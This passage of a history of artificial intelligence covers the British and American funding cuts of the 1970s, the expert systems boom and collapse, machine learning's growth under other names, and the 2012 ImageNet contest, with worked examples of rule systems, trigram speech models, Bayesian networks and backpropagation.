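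Historians also disagree about how independent the report was. Writing in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh says that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, makes the more limited claim that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes that steer as quite strong. But Agar traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a major paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to make it understandable to engine designers. On that reading, the council did not have to dictate the report's conclusions, because it had picked someone likely to distrust research with no clear use. Agar also found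 that Lighthill's three-part scheme closely resembled a diagram Michie had drawn for the same council in 1964.

### The change in American military funding

American AI depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded groups it trusted, without holding formal competitions or requiring specific results.

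Congress made this arrangement harder to defend in 1969, during the Vietnam War, when it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the pressure for military relevance continued, and in 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The amendment passed more than three years before the Lighthill report was published, although Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, which makes the two look simultaneous.

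Concern about military influence over universities motivated the restriction, so it would have come even if AI had met all its early promises. But AI's record affected how much the restriction hurt, because a laboratory with a working translator or speech recognizer could have shown an obvious military use, while one studying general principles of reasoning had a weaker case. AI also had few commercial sponsors to turn to instead.

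### Was there a first AI winter?

In Britain the evidence for a winter is fairly strong. The introduction to an online edition of the Lighthill report says the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among the academic establishment, including the research council, that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major program came out of a meeting in September 1982. A textbook quoted by Muehlhauser says the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Lighthill gave a more favorable account in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, claiming that the reorganization after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, while Michie, who had founded a laboratory there, "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own report, but the changes that hurt Michie may not have hurt everyone in the laboratory.

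Haigh argues that the winter never happened for the field as a whole. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership therefore grew by about 23% a year during the supposed worst years of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before them. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Google's count of words in printed books also shows "artificial intelligence" becoming steadily more common throughout the 1970s. Haigh adds in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, as the subject was entering the ordinary computer science curriculum.

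Haigh's figures measure interest in AI rather than funding, so they cannot show how much money the leading laboratories lost. A student could join SIGART without a research grant, and a book attacking AI adds to the count of printed mentions as much as a favorable one. Haigh accepts that any slowdown caused by DARPA would have hit those laboratories hardest. He also points out that their researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which may explain how trouble at a few laboratories came to be remembered as the history of the whole field.

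Nils Nilsson, who worked at one of those laboratories, the Stanford Research Institute, does not remember the late 1970s as a winter either. In a history of AI quoted by Muehlhauser, he dates the field's "boomtimes" from roughly 1975 to 1985. He acknowledges that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but says the promise of applications kept overall funding up. If so, money for AI in the United States moved from basic research to applications, which falls short of a winter. The word better describes American machine translation after 1966, and probably British AI after 1973.

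Belief in AI is harder to measure than funding, because people could lose faith in one goal while enthusiasm for the subject grew. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" as a freshman in 1974, when by many accounts the winter began. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks. Muehlhauser's reading of several histories suggests that by the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how difficult human-level AI would be. In the 1970s, according to Nilsson, the field turned from general problem solvers to programs with expert knowledge of a narrow subject. Lighthill had singled out one of these, DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals, as an excellent example of successful work.

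## 1980–1993: the expert systems boom and its collapse

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had helped build DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired. In the 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on programs of this kind, called expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow problem. Sellers mostly promised a useful product for one task, far less than the human-level machines that Simon and Minsky had predicted. The boom still ended in a worse slump than the one in the 1970s.

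### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case and applies the ones that fit. Suppose a computer maker uses four simplified rules to complete its orders:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
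2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add an empty cabinet.
4. If a controller is in a slot and a disk drive is unconnected, add a cable between them.

A customer orders a disk drive and a processor whose cabinet is already full.

| Step | Facts that matter | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
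| 1 | Disk drive, no controller | 1 | A controller joins the order |
| 2 | Controller has no slot, cabinet full | 3 | A second cabinet joins the order |
| 3 | Controller has no slot, second cabinet has room | 2 | The controller goes into the second cabinet |
| 4 | Controller in place, drive unconnected | 4 | A cable joins the order |

The program now stops because no rule's conditions hold. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4 followed from the facts of this order; nobody programmed it. If the first cabinet had had a free slot, the program would have run rules 1, 2 and 4, in that sequence.

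Keeping the rules separate from the engine makes the knowledge easier to reuse. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program. If the program held the tax rules explicitly, an employee could also ask it how two more deductions would change the tax bill. Someone would have to rewrite the code of an ordinary payroll program to get that advice.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how knowledge engineers collected rules by interviewing specialists, then tested drafts of the rules on sample cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. His group also removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept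 the engine for use in other fields. Companies later sold such empty engines as "shells".

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON, originally called R1, was the favorite example of the expert systems boom. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of computer components, so nearly every order was different, and a typical computer system had about 90 components. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where each component went. In December 1978, after several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed, Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University.

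McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how the rules accumulated. The first prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He showed its output to specialists and wrote new rules whenever they found a mistake. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. A rewrite in 1980 cut the total to about 500, close to the 480 that Haigh gives for the initial release.

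XCON had more trouble in regular use than in the test. From May to the end of 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were mistaken and another fifth came from errors in data people had entered, but the rest involved errors or gaps in XCON's knowledge. The factory also complained that XCON added necessary parts missing from an order, as it was designed to do. The factory needed a plan for the parts the customer had ordered while staff asked about the missing ones.

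XCON eventually saved $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, and Digital claimed savings of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. But the rules needed constant revision. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They judged its performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year.

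By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they would have cost about $6 million a year, so the systems were probably well worth their upkeep. A company that saved a tenth as much as Digital would have lost money on a team of that size.

### Who paid for the boom

Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1981, partly to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a large public program in response. He warned that Japan would otherwise overtake the country in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He also had a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded three companies.

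In 1983 DARPA, the US military research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, and the European Community set up a research program called ESPRIT.

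Private spending was also large. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares this boom with the present one, gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion for 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built expert systems for their own use. Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp sold shells and consulting. Symbolics, Texas Instruments and others sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

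Some projects had much wider aims than the typical expert system. Doug Lenat's Cyc was meant to hold enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and Lenat estimated that entering that knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Some customers also expected more than the technology could do. Roger Schank of Yale described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies, believing that such systems held everything a person knew. The developer insisted that this was what expert systems were, even after Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet.

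### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

Schank told this story at the 1984 meeting of the main American AI society, in a panel discussion published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and XCON's designer, a different McDermott, also spoke. Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among experienced researchers and set out a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". He added that he did not think this outcome very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

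The speakers disagreed about what would happen if AI disappointed people. Schank worried most about large companies. They were setting up AI groups whose members had often just read a book on the subject, and he expected the companies' executives to complain to senior defense officials when the groups produced little. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted many failures and a shakeout among companies, but expected government funding to hold steady or rise. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

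Even then, there was little evidence that expert systems were succeeding. An audience member asked for examples from the previous five years, other than XCON, that were working successfully. John McDermott named several but said he did not know how much some of them were used or how much money they saved.

Drew McDermott's worst case had six parts, and its deadline was 1989.

| Worst case | What followed |
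|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA abandoned its main vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing research toward high-performance machines. Speech recognition progressed well. |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | Wikipedia's *AI winter* says that the project's original goals disappeared quietly in the 1990s, a slower end than he described. |
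| Every start-up fails | The four shell companies named above all survived the 1980s. Senator reports that buyers acquired Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, while Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007 and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies did, but some groups continued under other names, and Digital still had its 59 maintainers in 1989. |
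| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but Communications of the ACM found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers. |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did. Companies sold much the same rule-based methods in the 1990s as "business logic". |

The decline followed the direction of McDermott's scenario but was slower and less complete, so Haigh overstates the match in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". Even so, the scenario was closer to events than McDermott's own view that a milder version was unlikely. Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about government money.

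### Why the boom collapsed

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. In the four-rule example, suppose the company starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will still add a separate controller, and rule 3 may add a cabinet to hold it. A person would see that the customer was paying for a useless cabinet, but the system has no rule for detecting the mistake. Senator adds that the systems lacked common sense, could not learn and coped badly with uncertain information.

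Because the programs could not learn, people had to update them. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts now needed AI specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of those specialists had pushed up wages. Most companies struggled to build the skills themselves, much as Schank had feared. Shells did not solve the problem, because they came without any knowledge, and collecting it was the main expense. Many systems also handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses saved doctors little time, since they spend most of their day on other work.

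Lisp workstations would probably have lost their market even if expert systems had thrived. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and the specialized machines could not keep up. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. XCON had also shown years earlier that rule-based programs did not need Lisp. By late 1980 its Lisp version took about 15 minutes of computer time per order, and McDermott expected a version in BLISS, a general programming language, to take about 1.5 minutes on the same type of machine.

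Government programs missed their own targets, although Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to DARPA's retreat from AI. According to Wikipedia, DARPA's Strategic Computing program stopped new spending on AI in 1988. The money had depended on promises of working military systems, and progress in speech recognition was not enough to protect the rest of the funding.

The computer scientist James Hendler traced part of the trouble back to the previous decade. Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, argued that three conditions combined, as Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes the account:

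- The US government cut AI funding in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry and turned to topics with less progress to show.
- The hardware needed for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing balance of power in research.

The first of these is the hardest to establish. A delay of five to ten years from the mid-1970s would put the effects in roughly 1980–1985, when the boom was growing, and Nilsson recalled that overall funding held up in the late 1970s. Earlier cuts could still have hurt by reducing the number of trained researchers. At the 1984 panel, Schank quoted a DARPA official as saying that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, but he blamed the shortage on high pay for developers.

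The panel better supports Hendler's second condition. Schank told the audience that he didn't much believe in expert systems and that products derived from AI "shouldn't be confused with AI". If researchers refused to count their most profitable products as AI, those products could do little to protect the field's reputation.

### Why relational databases lasted

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and let people search it without specifying how the computer should find each record. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers built impressive prototypes of both, start-ups with close ties to universities sold them, and the inventors of both later won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Relational databases became standard in large organizations, and their best-known vendor, Oracle,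 is one of the world's most successful businesses.

Relational databases were probably more successful than expert systems because companies could fill them with orders, wages and stock records that their staff produced anyway. To fill an expert system, a company had to extract knowledge that its specialists had never written down, and then keep revising it. An investor in 1984 could not have told the two technologies apart by their academic origins or the excitement around them. Some expert system methods survived in databases, since Oracle and other database makers added rule processing to their products.

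### How far the winter reached

Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some of the drop probably came from salespeople and investors leaving, since Schank had called the 1984 meeting a "show for all the venture capitalists".

Working applications declined less sharply. In 1989 AI researchers founded a conference that accepted only systems already in use. By Senator's count, it published 30 papers that year and between 16 and 18 a year from 1993 to 1996. AI also became more established as a university subject while its commercial reputation collapsed. A 1988 report on the American computer science curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and a 1991 model curriculum recommended that all students study them.

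South Korea had no comparable winter. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that the number of Korean articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" generally rose between 1981 and 2000. This count overstates AI research because the keywords also match neuroscience articles. But Shin also describes new funding from government and industry from the late 1980s, and a research community that formed after several scientists returned from the United States in 1985. Its first chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned in 1986 that the press was exaggerating AI's successes.

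Kim's group wanted Koreans to be able to use computers without learning English or struggling with a keyboard, so it worked on reading handwritten Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks that often look alike. Researchers who found existing methods inadequate turned to neural networks. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where researchers from twenty countries presented 300 papers.

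## 1980–2011: machine learning develops under other names

Expert systems depended on people to write and revise their rules. In 1980, as companies began buying these systems, a few researchers were already trying to write programs that could learn such rules from examples. Over the next thirty years, machine learning became a field with its own meetings, theory and products, though the people who built those products rarely called them AI.

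### A small field inside AI

Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell organized the first machine learning workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in July 1980. In an interview with Mitchell (2026) for *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich remembered about thirty people giving "thirty completely different talks". In *Machine Learning* (Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell, 1983), the organizers later said that learning attracted interest as a way around the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the difficulty of putting ever more knowledge into programs by hand.

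Dietterich and Mitchell both liked Ross Quinlan's talk best. It described a program that learned decision trees, which classify a case by testing one feature after another. The program learned to predict the winner of a simple chess ending with about 95% accuracy, and with 100% a year later. Dietterich said that researchers at the time expected each problem to have a particular logical expression as its one right answer. They were disappointed when a program found a different rule that fitted the data equally well, and they had no standard practice of testing such a rule on new examples.

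Mostow (1983) wrote in *Report on Machine Learning Workshop* that a 1983 workshop with 33 papers "felt like history in the making". The journal *Machine Learning* followed in 1986. In its opening editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) described a field that shared AI's preference for symbols over numbers. Langley hoped that learning methods would save years of labor on each new expert system.

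Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 gave the field a theory of how many examples a program needs. Suppose a program can choose among H possible rules and picks one that fits all m of its training examples, which are a random sample. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most e^(−εm) of fitting them all. The chance that any such bad rule fits is therefore at most H·e^(−εm). To keep that below δ, the program needs

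m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million possible rules, an error limit of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, 369 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and critics of deep learning were still questioning that assumption in 2018.

Neural network researchers held separate meetings, which began with a workshop at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a network model by the physicist John Hopfield. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* describes how the meetings grew into the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). The 2006 figure below comes from the Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory's *R.S. Michalski gives a banquet address* (2007).

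| Year | Meeting | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | First machine learning workshop | About 30 |
| 1982 | Caltech workshop on neural networks | 75 |
| 1986 | Neural network meeting in Santa Barbara | About 150 |
| 1987 | First NIPS conference, in Denver | About 600 |
| 2006 | International Conference on Machine Learning | About 500 |

The machine learning meetings that started in 1980 grew by about 11% a year, while combined attendance at AI conferences fell and only slowly recovered. In 2006, Carnegie Mellon announced the first university department of machine learning in the United States.

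### Speech recognition from word counts

The most influential statistical work of the period began outside this community. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, called for a halt to speech recognition research. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he insisted that computers would first need a native speaker's knowledge of language. The American military research agency ARPA began funding speech projects in 1971, and most tried to supply that knowledge as hand-written rules.

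IBM set up its own speech group in 1972. Its longtime head, Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that the company feared customers would soon have all the computing power they wanted, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Jelinek's group treated the problem as one of decoding a noisy message. Given a recorded sound A, the program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

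P(A|W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of that sound if someone says those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say them. The group thought the second term ought to come from English grammar, and a linguist offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead assumed that each word depends only on the two before it, and estimated the probabilities by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text.

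Suppose a cook dictates "add it to the rice" to a program trained on a million words of office letters. The program has to choose between "rice" and "right" for the last word. In these letters, "to the" appears 2,000 times and "the" appears 50,000 times (these counts are invented).

| Last word | Share of "to the" followed by it | Share of "the" followed by it | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
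| right | 30 / 2,000 = 0.015 | 250 / 50,000 = 0.005 | 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005 |
| rice | 0 / 2,000 = 0 | 5 / 50,000 = 0.0001 | 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 |

The first column gives "rice" a probability of zero, so a program using that column alone would get the word wrong however clearly the cook spoke. IBM addressed this with smoothing, which takes a weighted average of the three columns. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, "right" has a probability of 0.01055 and "rice" has a probability of 0.000031. "Right" is still about 340 times more likely, but the program will now choose "rice" if the sound fits "rice" more than about 340 times better than it fits "right".

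Zero counts were unavoidable because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and even 100 million words of text can contain less than 0.1% of them. IBM had about that much text because of the government's antitrust case against it. *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a warehouse of keypunch operators who typed up testimony from the case, which IBM's speech group then used as training data.

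By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words. Jelinek wrote that it ran in essentially real time, while Communications of the ACM says a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Jelinek's team planned to use special array processors, so the two accounts may describe different equipment.

The group then applied the same formula to translation, using the Canadian parliament's records in French and English. Many linguists rejected the approach. In 1969, Noam Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, as Ney (2012) recalled in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*. In 1988, an anonymous reviewer turned down IBM's first translation results, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science."

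By about 1992, statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules in the analysis of sentences, partly because they produced good results. According to Xiaochang Li's history *Divination Engines*, as reviewed by Green (2026), they also spread because DARPA (formerly ARPA) promoted shared tests, and statistical systems were the easiest kind to test. Their rapid adoption therefore reflects more than how well they worked.

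### Pearl's Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into the study of reasoning. Symbolic programs generally treated a statement as true or false, and the expert systems that allowed for doubt used fairly arbitrary rules. Pearl's Bayesian networks, the subject of a 1988 book, connect variables with arrows that show direct effects, and update every probability as evidence arrives.

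Mitchell gives the example of a network linking smoking, lung cancer and X-ray results. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's smokers and 0.1% of its non-smokers have lung cancer, and that X-rays look abnormal in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. For a smoker with an abnormal X-ray, the probability of cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.075

The X-ray raises the smoker's probability from 1% to 7.5%, but the same result raises a non-smoker's only from 0.1% to 0.8%.

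The arrows also keep large problems manageable. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, but the network needs at most 120 numbers if no variable depends directly on more than two others. Each number concerns a named belief, so the program, unlike IBM's word statistics, can show how it reached a conclusion.

Daphne Koller of Stanford and others developed ways to learn such networks from data. Machine learning had gone through most of the 1980s, in Mitchell's words, "without even noticing that statistics exist", but in the 1990s statistics became central to it and to much of mainstream AI.

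### Backpropagation and the return of neural networks

Researchers needed a way to train neural networks with more than one layer of weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized one, called backpropagation, in the journal Nature. Hinton told Mitchell that several groups had invented it earlier, and that his own group had shown it could learn useful internal representations.

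The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden unit h = f(w₁x) and one output y = w₂h. If the correct output is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². Training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate h and then y from the current weights.
2. Find how fast the error changes with the output, which is y − t.
3. Multiply by h to find how fast it changes with the last weight: (y − t)h.
4. Work backwards through the hidden unit to get the same figure for the first weight: (y − t)·w₂·f′(w₁x)·x.
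5. Change both weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

In a larger network, a hidden unit affects the output by several routes, and the method adds up their effects. The function f has to be smooth. Rosenblatt's perceptron instead used a threshold, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so step 4 would give no guidance.

Hinton's own demonstration used 112 facts about family relationships. The network trained on 104 of them, learning to predict the last term of each fact from the first two, and Hinton tested it on the other eight. That was slim evidence of what the idea could do, though Hinton sees the same idea in large language models. Dean Pomerleau's network at Carnegie Mellon was more striking, learning to steer a vehicle from camera images after about five minutes of human driving. Pomerleau recalled that on its longest trip it steered almost all of the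 roughly 100 miles from Pittsburgh to Erie.

DARPA had left neural networks out of its Strategic Computing program, but it commissioned a study of them in 1988. The study's leader, Jasper Lupo, expected them to "provide the next major advance in computing technology", according to Galanos's *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*. Neural networks did become that important, but more than twenty years later.

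### Out of fashion

By the late 1990s many researchers had moved from neural networks to other methods. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled the NIPS organizers remarking in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. This could reflect either prejudice against neural networks or weaker papers about them. But Simard and his colleagues got the best results on a standard test of handwritten digit recognition with a neural network.

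A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, and w·x + b equals +1 and −1 at the nearest examples on each side, the gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so training minimizes ‖w‖ while keeping the classes separated. This problem has a single best solution that standard methods can find, whereas a neural network may end up with different weights each time it is trained.

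Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries by combining inputs. A single layer of weights cannot compute "exclusive or" from x₁ and x₂ alone, but it can if the product x₁x₂ is added as a third input, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A mathematical shortcut called a kernel lets the program use vast numbers of such combinations without calculating each one. This method was a reasonable choice when data and computing power were scarce, because neural networks needed a lot of both.

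Canada supported some of the researchers who kept working on neural networks. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defense and partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute in 2004 to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and its early members included Yann LeCun. The program gave a scattered minority of researchers a common project when few others wanted to join them, though CIFAR has an interest in stressing its role, and groups in New York and Switzerland also continued this work.

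In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students applied neural networks to speech at Microsoft and, within months, matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. The same year three Google researchers argued in the paper "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that more data often helped more than a better algorithm. Much of what neural networks had lacked was data and computing power, so people who had taken their unpopularity as a sign that the method was exhausted were wrong.

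### Products without the AI name

In the mid-1980s, Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into its check-reading machines. By the end of the decade, Dragon NaturallySpeaking was turning continuous speech into usable text on home computers. In the early 2000s many e-mail programs filtered spam by comparing the words in a message with word counts from earlier junk and ordinary mail. Online shops and film services began recommending products based on customers' past choices. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had made its predictions of film ratings 10% more accurate.

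Few of these products carried the AI label. The "AI effect", by which a technique loses the name once it works, is a common explanation, but much of the period's history doesn't fit it, and Galanos calls it a "folk theory". It fits speech recognition fairly well, since ARPA classed it as AI in the 1970s and buyers of dictation software in the 1990s mostly thought of it as software. But IBM's speech group never considered its work AI, and neural network researchers avoided the term after their disputes with the symbolic camp. DARPA planners replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in a 1989 proposal in response to disappointment rather than success.

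Use of the label "AI" depended more on the field's reputation than on its results. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a founder of NIPS, told Fesenmaier that when he joined Caltech's faculty "nobody would say they were working in AI". That was around 1983, when expert systems companies were using the name to attract investors, so his memory probably reflects his own circle. In 2011 the organizer of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, but few accepted. The same year, IBM promoted Watson, a largely statistical system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as AI.

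Because this technology was often not called AI, much of its spread went unnoticed. Two historians of Strategic Computing, quoted by Galanos, wrote in 2002 that AI had failed as a grand program but was "ubiquitous in modern life" as components. The naming had less effect on estimates of how far away human-level ability was, because reading checks and filtering mail were narrow tasks. Its most serious effect was to lead people to misjudge how much room for improvement remained, since an observer who followed only what researchers called AI would have missed the gains that other groups were getting from more data. Naming cannot explain why so many machine learning specialists also underestimated neural networks, since they knew the work well.

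### Software agents and the Semantic Web

Expectations for symbolic AI also rose again in these years. In the mid-1990s, as the World Wide Web grew, researchers and companies imagined software agents that would search it and make deals for their users. By 1997 a standards body had published a common language for agents to exchange messages.

The Semantic Web was meant to give such agents information they could reason about. Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, and his co-authors set out the plan in a 2001 article. A clinic might state on its website, in a form programs can read, that Dr. Lee works there and that the clinic is in Leeds. Given a rule that doctors see patients where they work, an agent could infer that Dr. Lee sees patients in Leeds, even if no page included that fact.

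Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that although the Semantic Web has roots in symbolic AI, the ACM's standard classification of computer science puts it under information systems, in a different branch from AI. This helps explain why histories of AI leave it out. The Semantic Web is a poor example of the AI effect, because it stopped being called AI without achieving its main goal.

The plan had much the same weakness as expert systems. People had to write the statements, keep them accurate and agree across sites on what each term meant, often for little immediate benefit. Statistical programs could use ordinary web pages because they needed only text to count. Some of the plan's methods survived in knowledge graphs, the databases of linked facts that search engines use.

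## 2012–2026: machine learning moves from universities into industry

By 2011 neural networks had been used to read checks and improve speech recognition, but most computer vision specialists ignored them. The results of a 2012 contest changed their minds, and large companies began hiring people who could train neural networks. By 2025 companies were making nine out of ten notable AI models.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

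ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the Web, which paid online workers helped sort into nearly 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual contest that researchers ran on part of this collection from 2010. Each program trained on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. It could then give five labels for each new photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct.

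Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their network, now called AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The organizers changed some categories between 2011 and 2012, so the results are only roughly comparable, but the established methods had clearly stopped improving quickly.

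Those methods measured image features that people had designed, such as edge directions, and learned only how to combine them. AlexNet learned the features too. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position. Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 0, 0, 9 and 9, and a filter has the weights −1 and 1. Multiplying each neighboring pair by the weights and adding gives 0, 9 and 0, so the output is nonzero only where dark meets light. Training sets the weights by backpropagation. Later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones.

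Reusing weights keeps the network manageable. A filter that covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colors has 363 weights, while a unit connected to every point of a 224 × 224 color image would need 150,528 weights. AlexNet still had 60 million parameters. To stop it from memorizing its examples, the team randomly switched off some hidden units during training, a technique called dropout.

A network of that size needed far more labeled photographs than earlier contests had offered; the best-known of these had about 20,000 images in 20 categories. The network also needed graphics chips, which were built for video games and perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Toronto's rivals had access to the same photographs and could also use graphics chips, as a group from Amsterdam had done in 2011 to train a support vector machine for a related contest. Toronto's advantage was a method that could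 make good use of so much data and computing power.

| Year | Winner's affiliation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with two American universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% |
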